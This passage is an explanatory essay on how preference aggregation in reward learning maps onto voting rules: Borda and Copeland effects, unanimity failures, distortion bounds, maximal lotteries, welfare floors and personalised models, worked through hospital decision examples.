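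Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in 1929 in a paper on tournament results, and several people rediscovered it later. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the result for language models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They describe the problem as one of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data, such as who is answering.

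Suppose response X recommends the patient who would gain the most years, Y recommends the sickest patient and Z recommends a lottery. Suppose also that, as in the committee of five, three in five people rank the responses X-Y-Z and two in five rank them Y-Z-X. The win rates and fitted rewards below exclude comparisons of a response with itself, and X's reward is set to zero.

| Response | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average | Fitted reward |
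|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Y | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

Y gets the highest reward although X beats both other responses. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose Y over X and 82 per cent would choose Y over Z. The true figures are 40 and 100 per cent. Both predictions are wrong, but their average is 70 per cent, the same as the average of the true figures.

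If the Bradley-Terry model described these people accurately, this conflict could not arise, because the response with the highest score would also win every head-to-head vote. But no three scores can reproduce the percentages in the table, so the fitted scores match only the averages.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same ballots, with colours as the options, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. One argument for Y is that Borda, as Halpern and colleagues point out, favours broadly acceptable responses over those with narrow majority support and strong opposition. Critics reply that this gives bland responses an advantage.

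The defence is weaker because the result depends on how often people see Z. If the developer leaves Z out of the data, X wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with Y and gets a reward 0.41 higher, just as A won the Borda count once the lottery was removed. Y's win rate against Z is 0.4 higher than X's, while X's win rate against either of the other two responses is 0.1 higher than Y's. Y therefore gets the higher reward only if Z makes up more than a fifth of the responses shown. Whoever sets up the sampling has some of a committee chair's power over the outcome, perhaps without knowing it.

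The last stage of training can enlarge a small lead. Suppose the original model gives X, Y and Z equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives Y 51 per cent of the time, X 38 per cent and Z 11 per cent. With β = 10, it gives Y about 95 per cent of the time. A hospital's chatbot would then almost always answer Y, even if most people there prefer X to Y.

### Taking a majority vote on each pair first

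Some developers train on majority choices instead of the raw percentages, which changes the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects ask several people about each pair, keep only the majority's choice, and discard the rest as noise.

When a majority vote decides the label for each pair, every win rate is either one or zero. A response's average win rate is then the share of its head-to-head contests that it wins, and ranking responses by their number of wins is the Copeland rule. In the example, X wins two contests, Y wins one and Z wins none, so X now gets the highest reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions a related result for training in which one person labels each pair.

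With these labels, the proof needs a small fix. X now beats Y every time, so widening the gap between their scores always reduces the loss, and no finite scores minimise it. Adding a small penalty for large scores solves this and keeps the ranking the same.

The Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, but it treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as a unanimous one. It also ties the responses in a simple majority cycle. If three responses had the same support that A, B and C received from the doctor, the nurse and the patient, each would win one contest and all three would get the same reward. A choice that looks like data cleaning therefore determines whether broad acceptability or majority support counts for more.

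### Many versions of one answer

A language model can write the same answer in a dozen ways. The developer can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect, and they change how often each substantive answer appears in the comparisons.

Suppose the model writes three more paraphrases of X, and people are indifferent between the four versions. Z is now one response in six, which is less than a fifth, so every version of X overtakes Y. Adding three paraphrases of Y instead would also put X ahead, so Y would lose first place because it appeared more often. Majority labels do not solve this problem either. In the committee's cycle, where B beats C, adding a second version of C gives B two wins, while A still has one.

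*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a reward-learning method as robust to such near-duplicates if it gives a response and its near-duplicate almost the same reward, and if adding the duplicate hardly changes the rewards of the existing responses. Standard Bradley-Terry training does not meet this definition.

Their remedy is to weight the comparisons. They treat all possible responses as points in a space where similar responses lie close together. Each response in the data gets a weight w(i) equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss multiplies each comparison of i and j by w(i) · w(j) and adds a small penalty for large scores. Four versions of X then share roughly the weight that a single X would have had.

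In a synthetic case study, Procaccia and colleagues trained neural networks on texts GPT-4o-mini had written about three topics, including art and romance. When they added near-duplicates, the standard rewards for art and romance changed significantly, but the weighted rewards stayed roughly the same.

The weights depend on how the developer measures similarity and on what counts as the whole space of responses. The earlier proof still works with the weights in place of the shares D(j), so the threshold of one fifth applies here too. Y gets the highest reward if the hospital's measure gives Z's region a quarter of the space, and X does if it gives that region a tenth. The method stops accidental repetition from determining which response gets the highest reward, but someone still has to decide how much of the space to assign to lotteries.

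The guarantee also requires that small changes in a response produce only small changes in people's preferences. "Give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" differ by one character, so a crude measure of similarity might treat them as near-duplicates, even though the first could be the right dose and the second could be fatal.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

So far we have assumed that each response has its own separate score, and under that assumption Bradley-Terry training respects unanimity, as the Borda count does. A working reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. In the simplest version, the features are fixed and the reward is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of the features, like the scores in the self-driving car system.

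This limits the rankings it can produce. If the only feature were length, the reward could put the longest response first or the shortest first, but never the middle one. Ge and colleagues proved a more surprising result, which is that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can give one response a lower reward than another even when everyone prefers the first. This does not depend on such a limit, because they assume that each person's own ranking comes from some linear reward. The developer could therefore respect every unanimous preference by copying one person's weights.

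Hollender and Kraiczy explain how this happens with a small example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). In the version here, a reward model scores three answers by their detail and kindness relative to a plain answer. Everyone gives detail a weight of 0.5 and kindness a weight of 1. The squares of the reward model's weights must add up to one, which limits their size.

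| Answer | Detail | Kindness | Everyone's own score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Gentle | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the gentle answer to the plain one, but the learned reward ranks the plain one higher. The long answer appears in two of the three comparisons and is much more detailed, so putting almost all the weight on detail makes the model much more confident about both of those comparisons. The gentle and plain answers hardly differ, so ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss. People's own weights, scaled to the same size, would rank all three answers correctly, but their loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the learned weights.

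If people agreed and the weights had no limit, the developer could solve the problem by scaling up everyone's own weights until the model was nearly certain of every comparison. But when 60 per cent of people prefer one response and 40 per cent the other, a large gap between the two rewards in either direction makes the model confidently wrong about many people, so minimising the loss keeps the weights small. Ge and colleagues constructed an example with six responses and two camps that disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs. The reward that best fits those disagreements reverses the order of the one pair on which everyone agrees.

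Ge and colleagues show that a loss based only on majority choices reproduces the majority's ranking whenever that ranking exists and a linear reward can express it. But they also prove that no linear method that uses only the majority's choice in each comparison can guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected. Their own method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. This satisfies both conditions, but it assumes that everyone's ranking comes from a linear reward, which may be false.

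Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under ordinary loss-based training, unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. This holds when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and suitably bounded weights. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for degree one and 112 for degree ten. A larger model may therefore get a particular dataset right, but it will fail on some other dataset. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of the transformers that developers use in practice.

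Changing the data is more promising. The long answer dominated the example because two comparisons pointed in nearly the same direction, towards more detail, and involved large differences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if comparisons cover all directions evenly and all involve differences of the same size, a linear reward respects unanimity, even for responses nobody has compared. The proof requires at least two voters with different priorities. Developers can rescale the differences to the same size, but covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons.

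Even with such data, training may not follow the majority on every pair, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51 per cent of people care only about detail and 49 per cent only about kindness, following the majority on every pair means ignoring kindness. If two people in a hundred then switched from detail to kindness, detail would be ignored instead. Many people would prefer a reward that gives weight to both.

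They also suggest treating principles rather than people as the voters. Hundreds of people will rarely all prefer the same one of two responses, so a rule that sometimes overrides a unanimous preference may do little harm. Three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, will much more often all favour the same response. A company that trains a model on a written constitution therefore has more reason to worry about such a rule, because a response could be worse by every principle and still get the higher reward.

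### What researchers have measured

All of these theorems describe idealised training. The Borda result assumes the true percentages for every pair, but a developer has only a sparse sample. The unanimity result shows that a failure is possible, not that it is common, and Ge and colleagues stress that their findings are theoretical.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often such failures occur with real opinions. They used data from the Habermas Machine experiment, in which each group of five people ranked four of the machine's draft statements. In each trial they combined 500 groups and fitted one linear reward to 768 features of the text. They also found a wrong value in the original proof of the unanimity failure, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

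| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry training | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The method scores each response with a linear function plus a correction specific to that response. The corrected scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles among them allow. The method keeps the corrections small and adds a penalty when the linear function ranks a pair wrongly or by too narrow a margin. The developer then discards the corrections, because a new response would not have one, and uses only the linear function.

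The difference in majority preferences is large, but the percentages describe the same rankings used for fitting, so they do not show how well either method would work on new responses. The features also came from a fixed text model, whereas developers often train the features together with the reward. Five people agree unanimously far more easily than a large population does, so reversing 2.24 per cent of their unanimous preferences is less alarming than it would be with thousands of voters.

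Siththaranjan and colleagues tested part of the theory by training reward models for chatbots to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. The ranges revealed hidden context in the data, and using them made the chatbots significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This is good evidence that pooling people's answers can hide disagreements that matter in practice, but it does not show that any chatbot on the market ranks its responses by Borda score. To test that, researchers would need to know which responses people saw, how each person chose and what rewards the company's model assigned.

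## Rules designed for lasting disagreement

If people will keep disagreeing, a developer has alternatives to fitting one reward to everybody's answers. The developer can ask them for more information, choose by lottery, guarantee each person a minimum, or train different models for different people. The best choice depends largely on how much their answers reveal about what each person stands to gain or lose.

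### What one comparison hides

Suppose a hospital's chatbot can give answer X or answer Y, and the developer asks each of 1,000 people to choose once. If nobody cares which answer the chatbot gives, they all pick at random and split about 500 to 500. The split is about the same if half strongly favour X and half strongly favour Y. Halpern and colleagues give this as the reason one comparison per person can't show which of two responses has the broader appeal.

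A developer can tell the two populations apart by asking people about X and Y again. About half the indifferent people will change their answer, while hardly anyone in the divided population will. Halpern and colleagues report two studies in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. A developer could then pursue total welfare, the welfare of the worst off, or any other goal that depends on that distribution. Both studies assume that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and that the population meets some further conditions. Developers can also get the missing information by asking people to pick the best of three responses, and can get some of it by recording how long people take to decide.

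### How much welfare a rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility can be lost because of the missing information. They assume that each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1, on a scale that is comparable between people. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve to the average utility of the model the rule produces. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost, and a distortion of 5 means that the average utility could be as low as a fifth of what was achievable.

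The results depend on a parameter β, which is unrelated to the β in the earlier training formula. Here a person with utility u chooses response x over response y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so a larger β means people more reliably choose the response they prefer.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0.1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda rule |
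|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 55% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The fourth column comes from the formula

(β/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. It applies when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses. The last column is its square. It limits the loss from reward-based training without a penalty for drifting from the original model, since that training then picks the Borda winner. For large β, Gölz and colleagues show that this kind of training can lose a factor of at least about β, twice the best guarantee.

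The guarantee gets worse as answers become more reliable, because the answers then carry less information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. When β is small, the chance of choosing a response rises almost in proportion to how much better it is, so the percentages in a large sample are a good guide to average utilities. When β is large, someone who mildly prefers X and someone who strongly prefers it both choose X nearly every time, as they would on an ordinary ballot.

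Suppose that β = 10 and that 32 per cent of people value X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 68 per cent value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group always chooses X and the second chooses it 27 per cent of the time, so X wins about half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, because nobody prefers one of them to another. The developer therefore sees a result of about 50 per cent for every pair and cannot identify X, although its average utility is 0.32, about 4.7 times the 0.068 of each other answer. If there are many answers, a guess will almost certainly miss X.

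With two comparisons per person, X would stand out because about 37 per cent of people would choose it over both of two other answers, compared with 25 per cent if everyone chose at random. But the percentages would be almost the same if the 32 per cent hated X and the 68 per cent mildly liked it, and X would then be the worst answer. The developer would need other information to distinguish these cases, which is why the conditions in the studies of two comparisons matter.

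Reward-based training can do much worse when a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose β is 10 and people nearly always compare answers P and Q with a third answer, R, which the original model hardly ever gives. Almost everyone values R at 1, P at 0.1 and Q at 0, but two people in 10,000 value Q at 1 and both P and R at 0. R easily beats P and Q. Q does slightly better against R than P does because those two people always choose it. Q therefore gets a higher reward than P. The penalty stops the model from moving to R, so training moves it from P to Q instead. P's average utility is about 0.1, 500 times Q's 0.0002.

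Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion grows exponentially with β. Their example requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model tends to give. They leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A method that uses a maximal lottery achieves the best guarantee with or without the penalty. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. In the five-voter example, response X beats both Y and Z by 60% to 40%, so the maximal lottery puts all its probability on X, whereas reward-based training favoured Y.

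When majorities form a cycle, the maximal lottery has to randomize among the rules. Suppose separate groups of staff judge each pair of the hospital's rules. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 80 to 20, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The margins are therefore 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and the maximal lottery adopts A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6. This lottery selects a rule, whereas rule C selects a patient at random. The table shows that no challenger beats the maximal lottery.

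| Challenger | Against A (1/2) | Against B (1/3) | Against C (1/6) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 × 1/3 | −0.4 × 1/6 | 0 |
| B | −0.2 × 1/2 | 0 | +0.6 × 1/6 | 0 |
| C | +0.4 × 1/2 | −0.6 × 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so halving all three margins gives the same lottery. A single group of people with consistent rankings could produce the halved margins but not the original ones. If A's lead over B grew to 70 to 30, A's probability would, awkwardly, fall from 50 to 43 per cent, because a weaker B makes C a more useful choice.

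Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. The developer first trains a predictor of how often people would prefer one response to another, without scoring each response separately. The language model then plays a game in which it and an opponent answer the same question, and the preferred answer wins. The developer aims for a model that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent, and in practice trains it by playing it against versions of itself. A penalty can keep both players close to the original model.

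The proof that this achieves the best guarantee is short. Let L be 1/4 and let ℓ be (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(Lu − ℓv).

The Nash model wins at least half its comparisons with any permitted opponent, including the model with the highest average utility, W*. If W is the Nash model's average utility, averaging the inequality over people and responses gives 0 ≤ β(LW − ℓW*), so W*/W is at most L/ℓ. The fourth column of the distortion table uses this formula.

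Maximal lotteries preserve disagreement only when majorities form a cycle. If 51 per cent of people prefer X and 49 per cent prefer Y, the lottery always selects X. The 49 per cent get no more than they would from an ordinary majority vote, however long the disagreement lasts.

### Leaving a moral decision to chance

Supporters of rule C at the hospital already accept a lottery between patients with equal claims. Drawing one of several moral views at random is harder to defend, because the staff do not think the views are equally good. The case for it is strongest when majority preferences form a cycle, so that whatever the hospital adopts, a majority would prefer something else. A random draw then prevents any faction from picking the winner by controlling the agenda.

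A random draw suits a hospital that wants a fair settlement, but the case for it is much weaker if the hospital treats votes as evidence of which view is right. Suppose the votes leave it 60 per cent confident that A is right and 40 per cent confident that B is. If it always follows A, it has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If it uses a draw that picks A 60 per cent of the time and B otherwise, its chance falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent.

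How often the hospital draws also matters. A fresh draw for each patient gives every view some influence each week, but two patients in the same condition may get different treatment, and the hospital can give the one who loses no better reason than that the draw went against the principle that favoured her. A yearly draw treats all of that year's patients alike, but a faction may lose for the whole year. Either way, the hospital should remove some options before the draw. If one member in a hundred would sell the dose to the highest bidder, a hospital that drew among all members' views would sell one dose in a hundred on average.

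### Drawing a voter

Chance can also discourage people from misreporting their views. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. Suppose such a rule works for every possible combination of rankings, at least three options can win, and the rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

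The theorem covers only rules that leave nothing to chance. A random dictatorship draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that person's favourite. Voters never gain by lying, because if the nurse is drawn, she wants the rule to use her true favourite, and if someone else is drawn, her ballot makes no difference. Nobody is a dictator in the theorem's sense, because nobody knows beforehand whose ballot will count. Gibbard showed in 1977 that once chance is allowed, and voters may have any preferences over the options, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity. Maximal lotteries respect unanimity but are not random dictatorships, so a voter can sometimes gain by lying under them.

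However, a random dictatorship cannot select a compromise that nobody ranks first. If half the staff put A first, the other half put B first, and everyone thinks a fourth rule is almost as good as their favourite, the hospital will never adopt the fourth rule.

### What a model delivers to each person

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) puts these rules into a common framework. The framework assumes that each person's utility is linear in an outcome's features. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can include squares or combinations of simpler ones, but the assumption fails if the features leave out something people care about.

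Under this assumption, how well a model serves each person depends only on that person's weights and a list of numbers called the model's impact. For each question the model will face, we subtract one half from its probability of giving the first of the two possible answers, then multiply the result by the difference in features between the answers. The impact is the average of these products. Suppose a model that chooses between patients has an impact of +0.3 on years gained and −0.1 on urgency. A nurse with weights of 1 and 0 gets a welfare of 0.3. A doctor with weights of 0 and 1 gets −0.1, so she would be better served by a model that tossed a coin every time, which would have zero impact.

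The set of possible impacts is convex, so any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. A single model that answers with suitable probabilities can therefore give each person the expected welfare they would have under a random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary pooled training has the same impact as a very simple procedure, which answers each question by drawing one of the labellers (the people who supplied the comparisons) and choosing as that person would. The result requires the questions in use to match those in training. Fitting the reward stops when

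Σ (model's probability − share of labellers) · (difference in features) = 0,

with one term for each question, weighted by how often it comes up. The model's probability can differ from the labellers' percentage on a given question, but the differences cancel out for each feature. Since everyone's utility is a weighted sum of those features, they cancel out for each person's welfare too.

This result and the result that pooled training follows the Borda count come from the same equation, though they seem to conflict. If each response has its own score, each response is in effect its own feature, and the equation reduces to the one behind the Borda result. The fitted model then matches a random labeller on each response's average win rate, though not on each pair.

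Which of the two results applies depends on how the developer uses the scores. A model that chooses between two answers using the fitted probabilities behaves, on average, like a labeller picked at random. If the developer then trains it to seek the highest score, it gives the Borda winner almost every time. The random-labeller result therefore doesn't guarantee that the minority's views will survive later training.

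Pooled training also removes the incentive to lie only when every labeller always picks the answer with the higher utility. This is consistent with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because each question has only two answers and each person's welfare is a sum over the questions. But if people's answers vary, as they usually do, a labeller gains influence by answering more consistently than her real preferences would lead her to.

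### Limiting the harm to each person

The framework also lets a developer maximise average welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum, called a welfare floor. A floor of zero requires the model to serve everyone at least as well as a coin toss would. The best solution under such a floor gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

Suppose a model faces two equally common kinds of case. In the first kind, all 100 staff agree, and the answer they want is worth +1 to each of them compared with a coin toss. In the second, 70 staff disagree with the other 30. Getting their way is worth +1 to each of the 70 and +2 to each of the 30, and losing is worth −1 and −2 respectively. The table shows a person's total welfare over one case of each kind.

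| Rule | How often the 70 win a dispute | Each of the 70 | Each of the 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 100% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.10 |
| Highest average with a floor of zero | 75% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Random dictatorship | 70% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.04 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

In this example, the floor removes the harm to the 30 and lowers average welfare by less than 5 per cent. Random dictatorship does about as well, but it has no such guarantee. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its distortion is unbounded, since a small group may have a very strong preference that nearly everyone else mildly opposes. If the 30 stood to lose 4 points in each dispute, random dictatorship would leave them with −0.6.

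Floors let people gain by understating how well the model serves them. If the 30 claimed to gain only 0.5 from the cases on which everyone agrees, the model would have to decide more disputes their way to keep their reported welfare at zero, and their true welfare would rise from 0 to 0.5.

Some developers aim directly at the last row. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which estimates separate rewards for groups with different preferences and trains one model to make the lowest group's expected reward as high as possible. This protects minorities of any size, but it also means that a group's size has no effect on its influence. If the 30 in the example were a single person, the model would still toss a coin in every dispute. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups, because the method does not protect a badly served minority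 inside a satisfied group.

Helping the worst off requires comparing different people's welfare levels, as in Sen's framework. A floor of zero requires only knowing whether each person does better or worse than under a coin toss, although maximising the average above the floor still requires comparable units. The floor's weaker requirement is an advantage for moral judgements, which have no obvious common scale. The floor also fits the idea of a rule that nobody thinks worse than chance, though the people nearest it may include someone who objects to a decent practice.

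### Four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried these rules on existing data about kidneys, food donations, Moral Machine dilemmas and responses from language models. They fitted a set of weights to each person's choices and calculated how much welfare each rule would give that person. For the language-model data, they used the 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset who had made at least 20 comparisons, and described the responses by 15 features.

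| Data | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Accuracy of linear weights on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

A margin of 0.66 means the average question splits people 83 to 17. Random dictatorship loses least when majorities are large, because a randomly drawn person then usually agrees with most of the others. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which way a feature should count but differed over how much. In the other two datasets, they often disagreed on the direction.

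Among the 2,387 annotators, welfare varied widely under the rule with the highest average welfare, under pooled training and under random dictatorship. All three left some people worse off than they would have been under a model that chose at random. Setting a floor on each person's welfare removed this harm, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet. A developer would have to decide whether those people had unusual but serious objections or had answered carelessly, and may not be able to tell from their choices alone.

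These welfare figures are only as accurate as the fitted weights used to calculate them. For the Moral Machine, the weights predicted 60 per cent of people's new choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The food data came from just 19 people. The method also treats consistent answers as strong preferences, so some of the apparent differences in welfare may reflect how carefully people answered.

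The linear assumption held up fairly well. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for kidneys, and even there leaving them out would reduce average welfare by about 1 per cent. The largest such loss in any dataset was 4 per cent. This tests one kind of mistake about utility, and does not show that the chosen features include everything that matters to people.

### Different models for different people

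Sometimes no shared model is needed. Suppose half of a chatbot's users give response X a utility of 1 and Y a utility of 0, and the other half do the reverse. Any rule that treats all users the same, even one that chooses by lottery, has an average utility of 1/2. If the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it can give each user the response they want, for an average of 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this example to introduce a method that needs only one comparison per user. The developer lists groups in advance, such as parents and people over 60, and a user may belong to several. The method keeps a lottery over responses for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for her groups. After each comparison, it adjusts the lotteries and gives more weight to groups whose lottery would have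 done better than the mixture. With enough data, every group gets the best distortion guarantee in the earlier table, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response that the developer permits, their distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups. The distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random and 1.28 with Nash learning, which learns one lottery for the whole population. Nash learning therefore did worse by this measure than choosing at random. In a second test, which used language-model ratings of answers to why the sky is blue, the figures were 1.07 for their method, 1.74 for choosing at random and 1.36 for Nash learning. Random choice did badly partly because two of the six answers were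 wrong. All these figures are averages over simulated comparisons, and the researchers chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, which probably made treating groups separately look more useful.

Developers can also adapt a model to each individual. To avoid collecting thousands of answers from each person, they can describe each user's reward as a mixture of a few common components and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues note the worry that such a model may reinforce what its user already thinks and narrow the information she sees. This matters more for moral and political questions than for tastes in coffee, because someone who never meets a good argument against her view is less likely to notice a mistake in it.

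A more basic problem is that many decisions affect people other than the user. If Anna's assistant recommends giving the last dose to Anna and Ben's recommends giving it to Ben, each assistant may suit its owner perfectly, but only one person can receive the dose. If each doctor has her own model, a patient's chances again depend on who is on duty. The patient may also have had no say in how the doctor's model was trained, even though its choice could lead to his death.

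People can use personal models to settle matters that really are personal, such as how much detail a patient wants about her own prognosis, but somebody still has to decide which matters those are. Anna may think her assistant should be free to help her buy a scarce drug privately, while Ben, who will have to wait longer if she does, thinks her purchase is not a purely personal matter. Giving each of them a model that follows their own view does not resolve that dispute.
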